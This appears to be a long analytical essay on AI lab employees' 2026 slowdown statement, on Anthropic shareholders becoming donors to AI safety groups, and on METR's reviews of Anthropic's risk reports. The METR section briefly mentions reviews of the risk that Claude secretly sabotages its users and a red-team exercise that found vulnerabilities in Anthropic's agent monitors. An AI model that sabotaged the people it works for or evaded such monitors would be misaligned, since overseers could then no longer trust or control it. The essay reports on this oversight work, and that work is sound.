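Mowshowitz is almost certainly right about the signatures, because the signatories wanted very different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as @viemccoy, signed but did not favour stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary and wanted a plan in case it was. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had talked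 to many signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

The signatories could all sign because "pacing" can mean anything from a short delay to a long halt. Fist and Khan, who work on AI policy at the Institute for Progress, argued that anyone who wants to turn the statement into policy must first decide what the word means.

The vague wording also left the community's norm unclear. After 28 July, an engineer at OpenAI could be fairly sure that many colleagues and competitors wanted the option of a slowdown, but could not tell whether they would support using it or what they would think of a company that refused. If OpenAI declined to slow down in 2027, two signatories could reasonably disagree about whether it had gone against the statement.

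### When the employer agrees

A less flattering reading is that employees signed something their employers already wanted. The companies made signing easy, though neither promised to do anything differently. Anthropic announced its support for the petition and pointed to its own research from June. OpenAI wrote that the world might "at some point in the future" need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

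The statement also fits the companies' own account of why they keep going. The signatories' point about competition was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause promise in February. It may be a good reason, and many people in the safety community believed it long before Anthropic did. But because the two arguments overlap, an Anthropic employee could sign without implying that the company should have kept its promise.

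Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, found this unconvincing. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). He overlooks that nearly all the signatories were employees who could not stop anything. His objection is stronger against Dario Amodei. OpenAI had also just shown that a company could pause some of its training, at least briefly.

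The signatories could have asked for something more demanding. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face hack might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the hack crossed that threshold. If the 330 signatories from OpenAI had asked the company to say publicly whether it did, and to keep the pledge if so, they would have been holding their own employer to a standard when that could be very expensive. OpenAI would have been much less likely to endorse such a letter or help with its wording.

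There are also commercial reasons to doubt the companies' motives. Rules that slow everyone down tend to favour whoever is ahead, and critics suspected the labs of trying to change the rules just as Chinese open models were catching up. Four days earlier, OpenAI had also signed a letter supporting openly released models, alongside companies that opposed early restrictions. It could support both letters because neither obliged it to do anything.

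Still, this does not show that employees simply copied their employers. About 1,134 people, or 82% of the November total, had already signed when the two companies posted their endorsements. Most therefore signed before their company had publicly taken a side, although many probably knew or guessed what it would do. There is also little evidence that employees were pressured to sign. Between three quarters and nine tenths of Anthropic's staff did not sign on the first day, depending on which headcount is right, whereas nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed the 2023 letter to bring back Altman. Employees and executives may also have reached the same conclusion separately, since they had all just seen an AI system break into another company.

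Meta comes closest to a test of whether employees will sign when their employer disagrees with the statement. On the day the statement appeared, Mark Zuckerberg published an article in the Wall Street Journal arguing that it was dangerous to think of AI as safe only under extremely concentrated control. He also complained that other labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Yet 62 Meta employees had signed by that evening, 51 of them by name. They included Shengjia Zhao, the company's chief scientist, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk. Zhao wrote that AI was progressing at a rate society "might not be ready for".

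These employees took a position that their chief executive openly opposed, and many of them signed by name. But most had probably signed before his article came out, and they asked nothing of Meta itself. Zhao, whom Meta had hired away from OpenAI at great expense, was also in a safer position than most. The Meta signatures are still better evidence than the Anthropic ones, since nobody at Meta could expect to please the chief executive by signing.

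### What anonymity suggests

Among the signatories, 24% of those at Anthropic and 18% of those at Meta were anonymous. Google, which had neither endorsed nor opposed the statement, had the highest share at 35%. This suggests that fear of their employer was not the main reason people withheld their names, since anonymity should then have been most common at Meta and least common at Anthropic.

Differences in who chose to sign could explain some of this. Employees at Meta who worried about their jobs may not have signed at all, which would leave a small group of unusually confident people. At Anthropic, signing was so common that even cautious employees signed, and some of them preferred not to be named publicly. They may have wanted to avoid online abuse or attention from journalists. Others may have been wary of the government, which had blacklisted Anthropic five months earlier. One Anthropic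 signatory, who did give his name, described himself as a foreign national, and people who depend on a visa to live in the US have reason to be careful.

So the differences between companies in July are weak evidence about fear of employers. A comparison over time at OpenAI is more suggestive. All four people who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 while working at OpenAI were anonymous, while 82% of OpenAI's signatories in 2026 gave their names. The later group had the company's approval, but that was probably not the only cause of the change, because by then OpenAI had also dropped its non-disparagement terms and AI risk had become a much more ordinary thing to talk about.

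### What the companies and the government have done since

Two signatories went further within weeks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September that racing forward regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands how much is at stake, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Jacob Coxon, who had signed as an Anthropic researcher, announced that he was leaving the company and publicly warned about the danger of AI. He is one of the few signatories known to have made a personal sacrifice for such views, though he may well have left even without the statement.

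Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments also try to involve authoritarian countries (Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Altman agreed within hours. Days later OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compared it to the industry-run regulator that oversees American brokers. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

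The companies' proposals were in line with Schulman's comment on the statement, which expressed hope that labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. They also gave the companies a large say in their own supervision. Experts and former government evaluators criticised this in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), saying that the two labs appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set their own safety rules.

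The government moved more slowly. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the administration to release its unpublished voluntary framework for AI security (Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By early December there were still no new federal laws, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's latest proposals as "regulatory capture", arguing that large labs could afford to comply and start-ups could not.

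One reader of Mowshowitz's post had predicted this, arguing that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, and that officials in Washington had little reason to listen. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because officials don't know which issues matter and need credible signals to justify acting. Both may be right, since a letter can help officials justify acting without making them want to act.

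The clearest sign of restraint came from Anthropic. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a race this close, and Anthropic made it without waiting for the international tools that the signatories had wanted. The statement may have made the decision easier, but so did the incidents of the summer and autumn, and Amodei did not need the statement to form his view.

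Employees may have contributed more through private argument. VandeHei and Allen report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic now believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. The July statement, by contrast, made no demands of the employees' own companies.

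## Anthropic shareholders as donors to AI safety research

About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged some of their shares to charity, and the company adds shares of its own. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, these donations have been worth tens of billions of dollars on paper. Some of the money will probably go to groups that test Anthropic's models, criticise its policies or campaign for laws to restrain it. Many of the employees who signed the July statement could therefore soon be funding the outside researchers who judge their company. Several of the community's longer-standing donors also have ties to Anthropic.

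### Who pays for work outside the labs

Coefficient Giving, which pays for most of MATS, is the largest donor to AI safety research. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article from mid-2026, puts its AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. That is probably too low, because Transformer counted more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025, which would leave only about $131 million for the previous seven years. The newsletter also gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's total for all causes, but Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports more than $8 billion since 2014. The newsletter's totals for other funders may be just as rough.

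| Funder | Reported funding | Tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $205 million for AI, January 2024 to late 2025 | Main donors invested early; a cofounder works there |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $150 million since 2019, perhaps not all for AI | A major backer led an early investment round |
| Longview Philanthropy | $198 million for reducing AI risk | None reported |
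| US National Science Foundation | $10.9 million program | Indirect, through its partner Open Philanthropy |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | Over £15 million at launch in 2025 | Anthropic is a backer |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million at launch in 2023 | Anthropic is a contributor |

Even the two government programs share funders with the rest of the field. Anthropic also gives money directly. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the company gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards. Anthropic has promised additional money to other causes, including $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs.

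With so few large donors, a group's income can change abruptly. Redwood Research, which criticised Anthropic for accidentally training on its models' reasoning, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell to $6.5 million, enough for a little over two years at that rate. The most likely explanation is a large grant meant to last several years, so the drop doesn't show that Redwood had displeased anyone. But it would need one or two big donors to fund it again fairly soon.

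The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation, said the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He was not neutral, because Coefficient Giving had just turned down his request for $1 million, but the figures mostly support his claim.

### Tallinn, Moskovitz and Karnofsky

Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund and is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI, including on how it calculates the ratings, and that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

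Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, were also early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told the New York Times that they had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The transfer removed their personal financial interest in Anthropic, but if the nonprofit still owns the shares, the size of its future grants depends on the share price. They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether any of that money will go to AI safety.

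Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's cofounder, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced the funder's grants. He no longer works at Coefficient Giving, so the more plausible worry is that his former colleagues may find it awkward to fund a harsh critic of a company run by people they know.

### How employees' shares become donations

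Anthropic's match depends on when an employee joined. Canelakes describes plan documents, filed with the stock market listing, under which the company gives three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every share pledged by newer staff. Employees have said publicly that early staff can have up to half of their equity matched, and later staff up to a quarter. Anthropic advertised the 3:1 match on its job board in 2022 and apparently reduced it for people who joined from 2025 onwards.

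An early employee with $10 million in shares could therefore pledge $5 million and direct four times as much to charity:

$$\$5\text{ million}+3\times \$5\text{ million}=\$20\text{ million}$$

The employee would keep the other $5 million. A newer colleague with the same $10 million could have at most $2.5 million matched, for a total of $5 million. Those who joined when Anthropic was small therefore have the most influence over where the money goes, and many of them probably came from the safety community.

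TechCrunch's estimates, which Canelakes cites, suggest how much of the pledged stock gets the higher match. At $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion and would receive about $53 billion in matches, or 2.3 times as much. If a fraction $x$ of the pledged stock is matched 3:1 and the rest 1:1, then

$$3x+(1-x)\approx 2.3,\qquad x\approx 0.65$$

About two thirds of the pledged stock seems to qualify for the 3:1 match. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and if half of them take part, the average pledge is nearly $9 million before matching. The typical pledge is probably much smaller, because early employees own far more stock.

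The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their equity. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the listing price of $83, their combined pledge was worth

$$7\times 240\text{ million}\times 0.8\times \$83\approx \$112\text{ billion}$$

The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth was worth nearly $80 billion at the company's last private price, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. In its filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders could change their minds. However, at least one employee has described his own pledge of half his shares as legally binding.

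Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. It has not yet explained in detail how the fund will be run. If the fund supports outside safety research, that funding would create the most direct form of dependence on the company, because Anthropic itself would be the donor.

Owning Anthropic shares gives charities little say over the company. Anthropic pays the employee match in Class N shares, which generally carry no vote (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities that already own shares have irrevocably handed their votes to Dario Amodei. A charity that disagreed with how Anthropic was run could sell these shares but couldn't use them to vote against management.

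### What happens when the share price moves

All these sums are in Anthropic stock, so they rise and fall together. The table assumes that the number of pledged shares stays the same.

| Share price | Employee pledges and match | Public Benefit Fund | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $59 (roughly the last private price) | $47 billion | $50 billion | $79 billion |
| $83 (listing price) | $66 billion | $70 billion | $112 billion |
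| $95 (early trading) | $76 billion | $80 billion | $128 billion |
| $120 (about the price on 4 December) | $96 billion | $102 billion | $161 billion |

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Fortune reported in December that they had briefly fallen below the listing price, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it.

Most of this money won't go to AI safety. Pollard describes charities preparing for donations to poverty relief and animal welfare, and at least one founder plans to give to a government savings program for children. But just 1% of the employee pledges and matches would give AI safety about $660 million at the listing price, more than three times what Transformer found Coefficient Giving had spent over nearly two years.

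Suppose a nonprofit expects $4 million next year from donors with no stake in Anthropic. An early employee also plans to give it 20,000 shares, which Anthropic would match with another 60,000. If $P$ is the share price in dollars, its expected income in millions is

$$4+0.08P$$

At $83 a share, it can expect $10.6 million. At $120 it can expect $13.6 million, 28% more, and at $59 it can expect $8.7 million, 18% less. A manager who hired staff based on the highest figure might have to lay some of them off a few months later.

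The field has already lost one donor whose wealth depended on a single company. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety groups lost about $32 million a year in grants, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. FTX was a fraud, so its collapse is a poor guide to how likely Anthropic is to collapse, but the groups it funded relied on one company's fortunes, as groups funded by Anthropic shareholders do.

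A nonprofit can protect itself by selling donated shares as soon as it receives them, but as of December 2026 most of the shares have only been promised. Canelakes reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that the founders may have to wait until November. Even then, employees may put shares into donor-advised funds, which let them take the tax deduction immediately and choose charities later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could take years to reach a charity.

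For now, many groups are hoping for money they have not yet received. Organisations that want a grant may go through something similar to Merton and Kitt's anticipatory socialization. A director may soften a report about Anthropic in 2026 because of a donation that might arrive in 2028, and might never learn that the donor would have been happy with the original.

One nonprofit's report is unlikely to move the share price of a company worth well over a trillion dollars. But some groups want governments to halt the training of more powerful models, and a halt might cut Anthropic's share price severely. If the imaginary nonprofit above campaigned for a halt and the price then halved from $83, it would lose $3.3 million, or 31% of its expected income, and might have to lay people off.

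### Joe Carlsmith's safeguards

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research, to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that investigated how dangerous advanced AI might be. He explained his decision publicly before he started.

The explanation was unusually critical of his new employer. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He did not think Anthropic had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He could imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wished he were more confident that it would. He still thought the company probably did more good than harm, and that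 he could do useful work there.

Carlsmith wanted to stay free to say such things. He agreed to get approval for writing about his own work at Anthropic, but could write about AI in general without approval as long as he made clear he spoke only for himself. He would keep the communications staff informally updated. If he could no longer write what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also planned to keep talking to people with different views, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose their value.

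One reader asked Carlsmith why someone who might need to judge whether a model was safe would accept a large personal stake in selling it. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and more serious for company leaders, who have more stock and more influence. But he gave weight to what he could donate, and also to his own freedom, security and family. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he understood his role better.

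Another Anthropic employee doubted that equity biased them much. They had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money and had never noticed thinking about their shares. Friends at work, a stable high-status job and the wish not to hurt people's feelings seemed to them like stronger sources of bias. A reader replied that people often don't notice what influences them. That is true, but the employee could still be right that the other influences are stronger, in which case giving up the shares would leave the larger bias in place.

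Owning shares can arguably even make an employee more persuasive. Someone who calls for an expensive delay can tell colleagues that it will cost all of them money, including the speaker. This probably works better inside the company than outside it, where people can't easily tell what is in Anthropic's interest.

Nearly all of Carlsmith's safeguards depend on his own judgment, and outsiders can't check his finances or his conversations at work. But he published his views at length before he joined, which gives readers a baseline like the one Newcomb had for his students. If he becomes much less worried about Anthropic, readers will be able to see the change, but they won't be able to tell whether new evidence or new colleagues caused it.

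### Whether the money narrows what people say

Donations from Anthropic's employees can influence research without anyone at the company instructing a grantee. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises a forum essay from March 2026 describing how this could happen. People from effective altruism join Anthropic and become rich, then give through advisers and grantmakers who share their outlook. These donors see groups that help the company operate more safely as good investments, but may find groups that think it should stop unreasonable and give them less. After some years, the surviving groups would mostly be ones that Anthropic's employees like, even if each group had been completely honest.

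The essay argued that a group should be judged by whether it could still publish something that badly hurt its donors, not by whether it currently wants to. A sincere organisation that agrees with Anthropic would have no occasion to find out whether it could. The standard is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, because neither praise nor silence counts against it.

The author predicted that within five years, money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that had recommended binding limits on AI development would have grown more slowly than the rest. The first prediction could come true just because Anthropic's employees are so rich, without anyone's conclusions having changed. The second is more informative, but such groups might also grow slowly because their campaigns were failing. One could learn more by checking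 whether groups that receive this money become gentler towards Anthropic than towards OpenAI.

Anthropic's donors may disagree enough to prevent this. If half the staff take part, there will be about 2,650 donors, many more than the few dozen grantmakers who now work on AI safety worldwide. Carlsmith, for example, supports a well-designed global ban on superintelligence until people understand how to build it safely. One employee might fund the whole budget of a group that a colleague considers extreme. But employees also share an employer, a social circle and often advisers, and most people who thought Anthropic should close would not have taken a job there.

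Tallinn is a better example of a donor whose giving does not follow his investments. He cofounded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking every lab to pause for six months. SaferAI, which he funds, has lowered Anthropic's rating three times, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. It still listed Anthropic first among the companies it rated, which may well have been accurate. Tallinn was still SaferAI's main donor in mid-2026, even though it had criticised a company he had invested in. This is about the best evidence available on the question of dependence.

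Other grantees have been critical. The Center for AI Safety received nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, yet its director, Dan Hendrycks, complained about Anthropic's influence on interpretability research, though his role as an adviser to xAI gave him other reasons to. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, reported on the funder's dominance and on its staff's personal ties to the field. These cases show that criticism is possible, but not how many other people decided against it.

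Transformer disclosed its funding in the same article, which lets readers allow for possible bias. Disclosure takes little effort, so groups that rate AI companies have little excuse for not doing it. But readers can't correct for a bias of unknown size, and disclosure doesn't help with reports that never appear because nobody funded them.

Recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision, works well when one grantmaker is married to an applicant. It works less well when most of the available donors own shares in the same company, since there may be nobody left to decide. It might be better for employees to donate shares to a fund early, let it sell them, and leave the grants to people with no stake in Anthropic, though donors may not want to give up some control. Nonprofits could also refuse such money, as METR refuses payment from the labs it evaluates.

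### What drug trials suggest

Medicine has much better evidence on whether funding affects conclusions. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Cochrane is a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence.

Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in every 100 independent studies had favourable conclusions, about 67 in every 100 industry-funded ones would. For harmful side effects the ratio was 1.37, but the interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

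The industry-funded studies did not seem to be worse science by the usual checks, and they were more likely to have kept patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies did (0.70 to 0.98). Some of the bias therefore seems to come from how researchers describe their findings. This is worrying for AI safety, because evaluators often have to judge whether ambiguous behaviour in a test amounts to a serious risk.

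The review does not prove that money caused all of the difference. Companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work, which would make favourable results more common even if every researcher was scrupulous. They can also compare their drug with a weak treatment or delay publishing a disappointing trial. An Anthropic employee who gives to a research group usually doesn't control the design or the data, as a drug company often does, so employees' donations probably have a smaller effect, and a smaller one still when the money passes through an independent grantmaker.

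On the other hand, a drug trial usually has a published plan and a defined outcome, and a regulator may examine the results. Much AI safety research has none of these, which leaves researchers more room to interpret their results. The comparison with drug trials fits best where Anthropic itself pays for a study of its own models or controls the data, and worst for a group that studies AI in general and has many donors. It could also fit the Public Benefit Fund if that ever supports evaluators.

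No comparable review of AI safety research seems to exist. Someone could start one by collecting outside assessments of Anthropic, recording who paid for each, and asking readers who don't know the funder to rate how favourable the conclusions are. Ideally, this would begin before spring 2027, when many employees will first be free to give away most of their shares.

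## METR as an outside reviewer of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risk and evaluates frontier models, refuses Anthropic's money. Like any such nonprofit, it still needs Anthropic's permission to learn much about the company's most advanced work. Since 2025 it has reviewed Anthropic's reports on how dangerous the company's models are, and in November 2026 it publicly disputed part of one.

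Outside review gives employees an assessment of their employer's safety claims that the employer did not write. An engineer who maintains Anthropic's billing software can't easily tell whether a Risk Report is careful or complacent, and the people best placed to tell her are often the colleagues who wrote it. METR's reviewers have seen confidential evidence that many employees haven't. If they find a claim too reassuring, an employee who privately thought the same has better grounds for saying so at work.

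In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky worried that people who know enough to review a lab often have friends there, and that Anthropic employees might fund their own company's reviewers. He was still excited about outside review and thought it could have a very large effect, but called it "quite experimental".

### Where METR comes from and who pays for it

METR began as the evaluations team of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, published its case for responsible scaling policies a week later, and took its present name in December. METR therefore reviews reports that Anthropic writes under a kind of policy METR proposed. It knows what such policies were for, but it also has some stake in those policies appearing to work.

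METR says on its home page, "We inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems." On a donation page, it says it helps "companies and wider society" understand those risks and capabilities. Companies and the public may want different things when a finding would embarrass a company.

METR's staff are close to the labs. Beth Barnes, who became its head of research in 2024, came from OpenAI. METR shares the Constellation building in Berkeley with some lab employees, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and adds that several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient Giving. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR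 would probably fail such a test. Gyges sensibly suggests that METR could pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result.

METR seems more independent of the labs financially than socially. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It refuses payment from the labs and can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". This rule addresses the financial part of Karnofsky's worry, at least for direct gifts. As worded, it doesn't clearly cover a former employee who kept their shares, or an employee who gives to a fund and lets the fund choose the recipients.

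Gyges also traced some of METR's money back to Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center and a program at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. The RAND program recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects there was a tacit understanding that METR would get this money, but admits there is no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14%, and METR could probably manage without it.

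METR does accept free tokens, the units in which labs sell use of their models. Gyges argues that these are worth millions of dollars and that a group which takes them isn't financially independent. It would be odd to expect a reviewer to pay for the tokens needed to test a model. But Gyges's objection is stronger for the tokens METR says it uses for research and engineering, because it would otherwise have to pay for them.

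### What METR made of earlier reports

*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's first review of this kind, examined the risk that Claude might secretly undermine the people using it. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and showed METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR hoped the review would lead to more rigorous scrutiny, but warned that its methods would not hold up if a company tried to game the review.

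In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. That month a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had initiated the exercise, which is one of the few documented cases of a lab employee inviting an outside peer to look for faults in their own company's safeguards.

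METR was much harsher in May. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

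METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Opus 4.6 had been available for some time by then, and neither METR's own tests nor public experience suggested that it could automate a major field. If METR had had to rely only on Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed.

This review had some effect. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along lines the two had discussed, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed the planned changes. METR also published its original review and recommended that people read that one. With only the improved report and a milder review of it, readers might never have learned how weak the first version of the report was.

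METR has examined other labs too, and in October 2026 it reported weaknesses in the way OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR kept its access to Anthropic after its criticism in May. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held around fifteen interviews with staff. The team's work adds up to a little over half a year for one person, at a company with about 5,300 employees.

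The team was small, but Anthropic gave it extensive access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included data on the company's training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal analyses of how much AI was speeding up work, and forecasts for a future model.

Midway through this work, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR this access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

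METR published its findings on 5 November. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared the growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
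| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The index, with other choices of analysis | Not applicable | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Not reported |

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

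METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic makes 0.9 years of extra progress each year, and AI's share of the extra would be

$$0.8\times 0.9 = 0.72\text{ years}$$

Without that contribution, Anthropic would still have been moving at about 1.2 times its earlier speed. Some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably had other causes.

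The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. Some news coverage left this out. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The index mostly measures improvement at tasks with clear answers, and models can improve faster at these than at choosing which research questions are worth asking.

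According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. That makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding. He was surprised only by others' surprise, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing. His point about the finding is reasonable, but Anthropic had said something more reassuring in August.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public Risk Report that month, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how this differed from the private version that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator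 pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times.

The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and it was right, because two was Anthropic's own threshold for automated research. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have thought the company was well below that threshold.

METR separately reviewed this part of the August report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, though it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning line.

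Only someone with access to the confidential version could have noticed the gap between the two reports. Anthropic had promised unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, so some of them could presumably have noticed it too. If any of them objected, they did so privately. METR's reviewers could point out the gap in public without criticising their own employer.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than her colleagues' official finding. Based on their report and Anthropic's policy, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, five days after METR published its report, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company relied on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected, not on observations of current ones. Its policy allows this because it counts expected speed-ups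 as well as observed ones.

Anthropic could therefore accept the conclusion without conceding that its August report had been misleading or that its July models had crossed any line. The timing suggests that METR had some influence. A company about to go public has to be careful about what it leaves out of a filing, and an omission would have been harder to defend once an outside evaluator had published an estimate of about two.

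Anthropic might also well have made the announcement anyway. Mowshowitz notes that the company had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times in its report on a Haiku model. Its estimates were rising so quickly that it would soon have had to say something.

### What Anthropic held back

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it was protecting confidential details that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and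 could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

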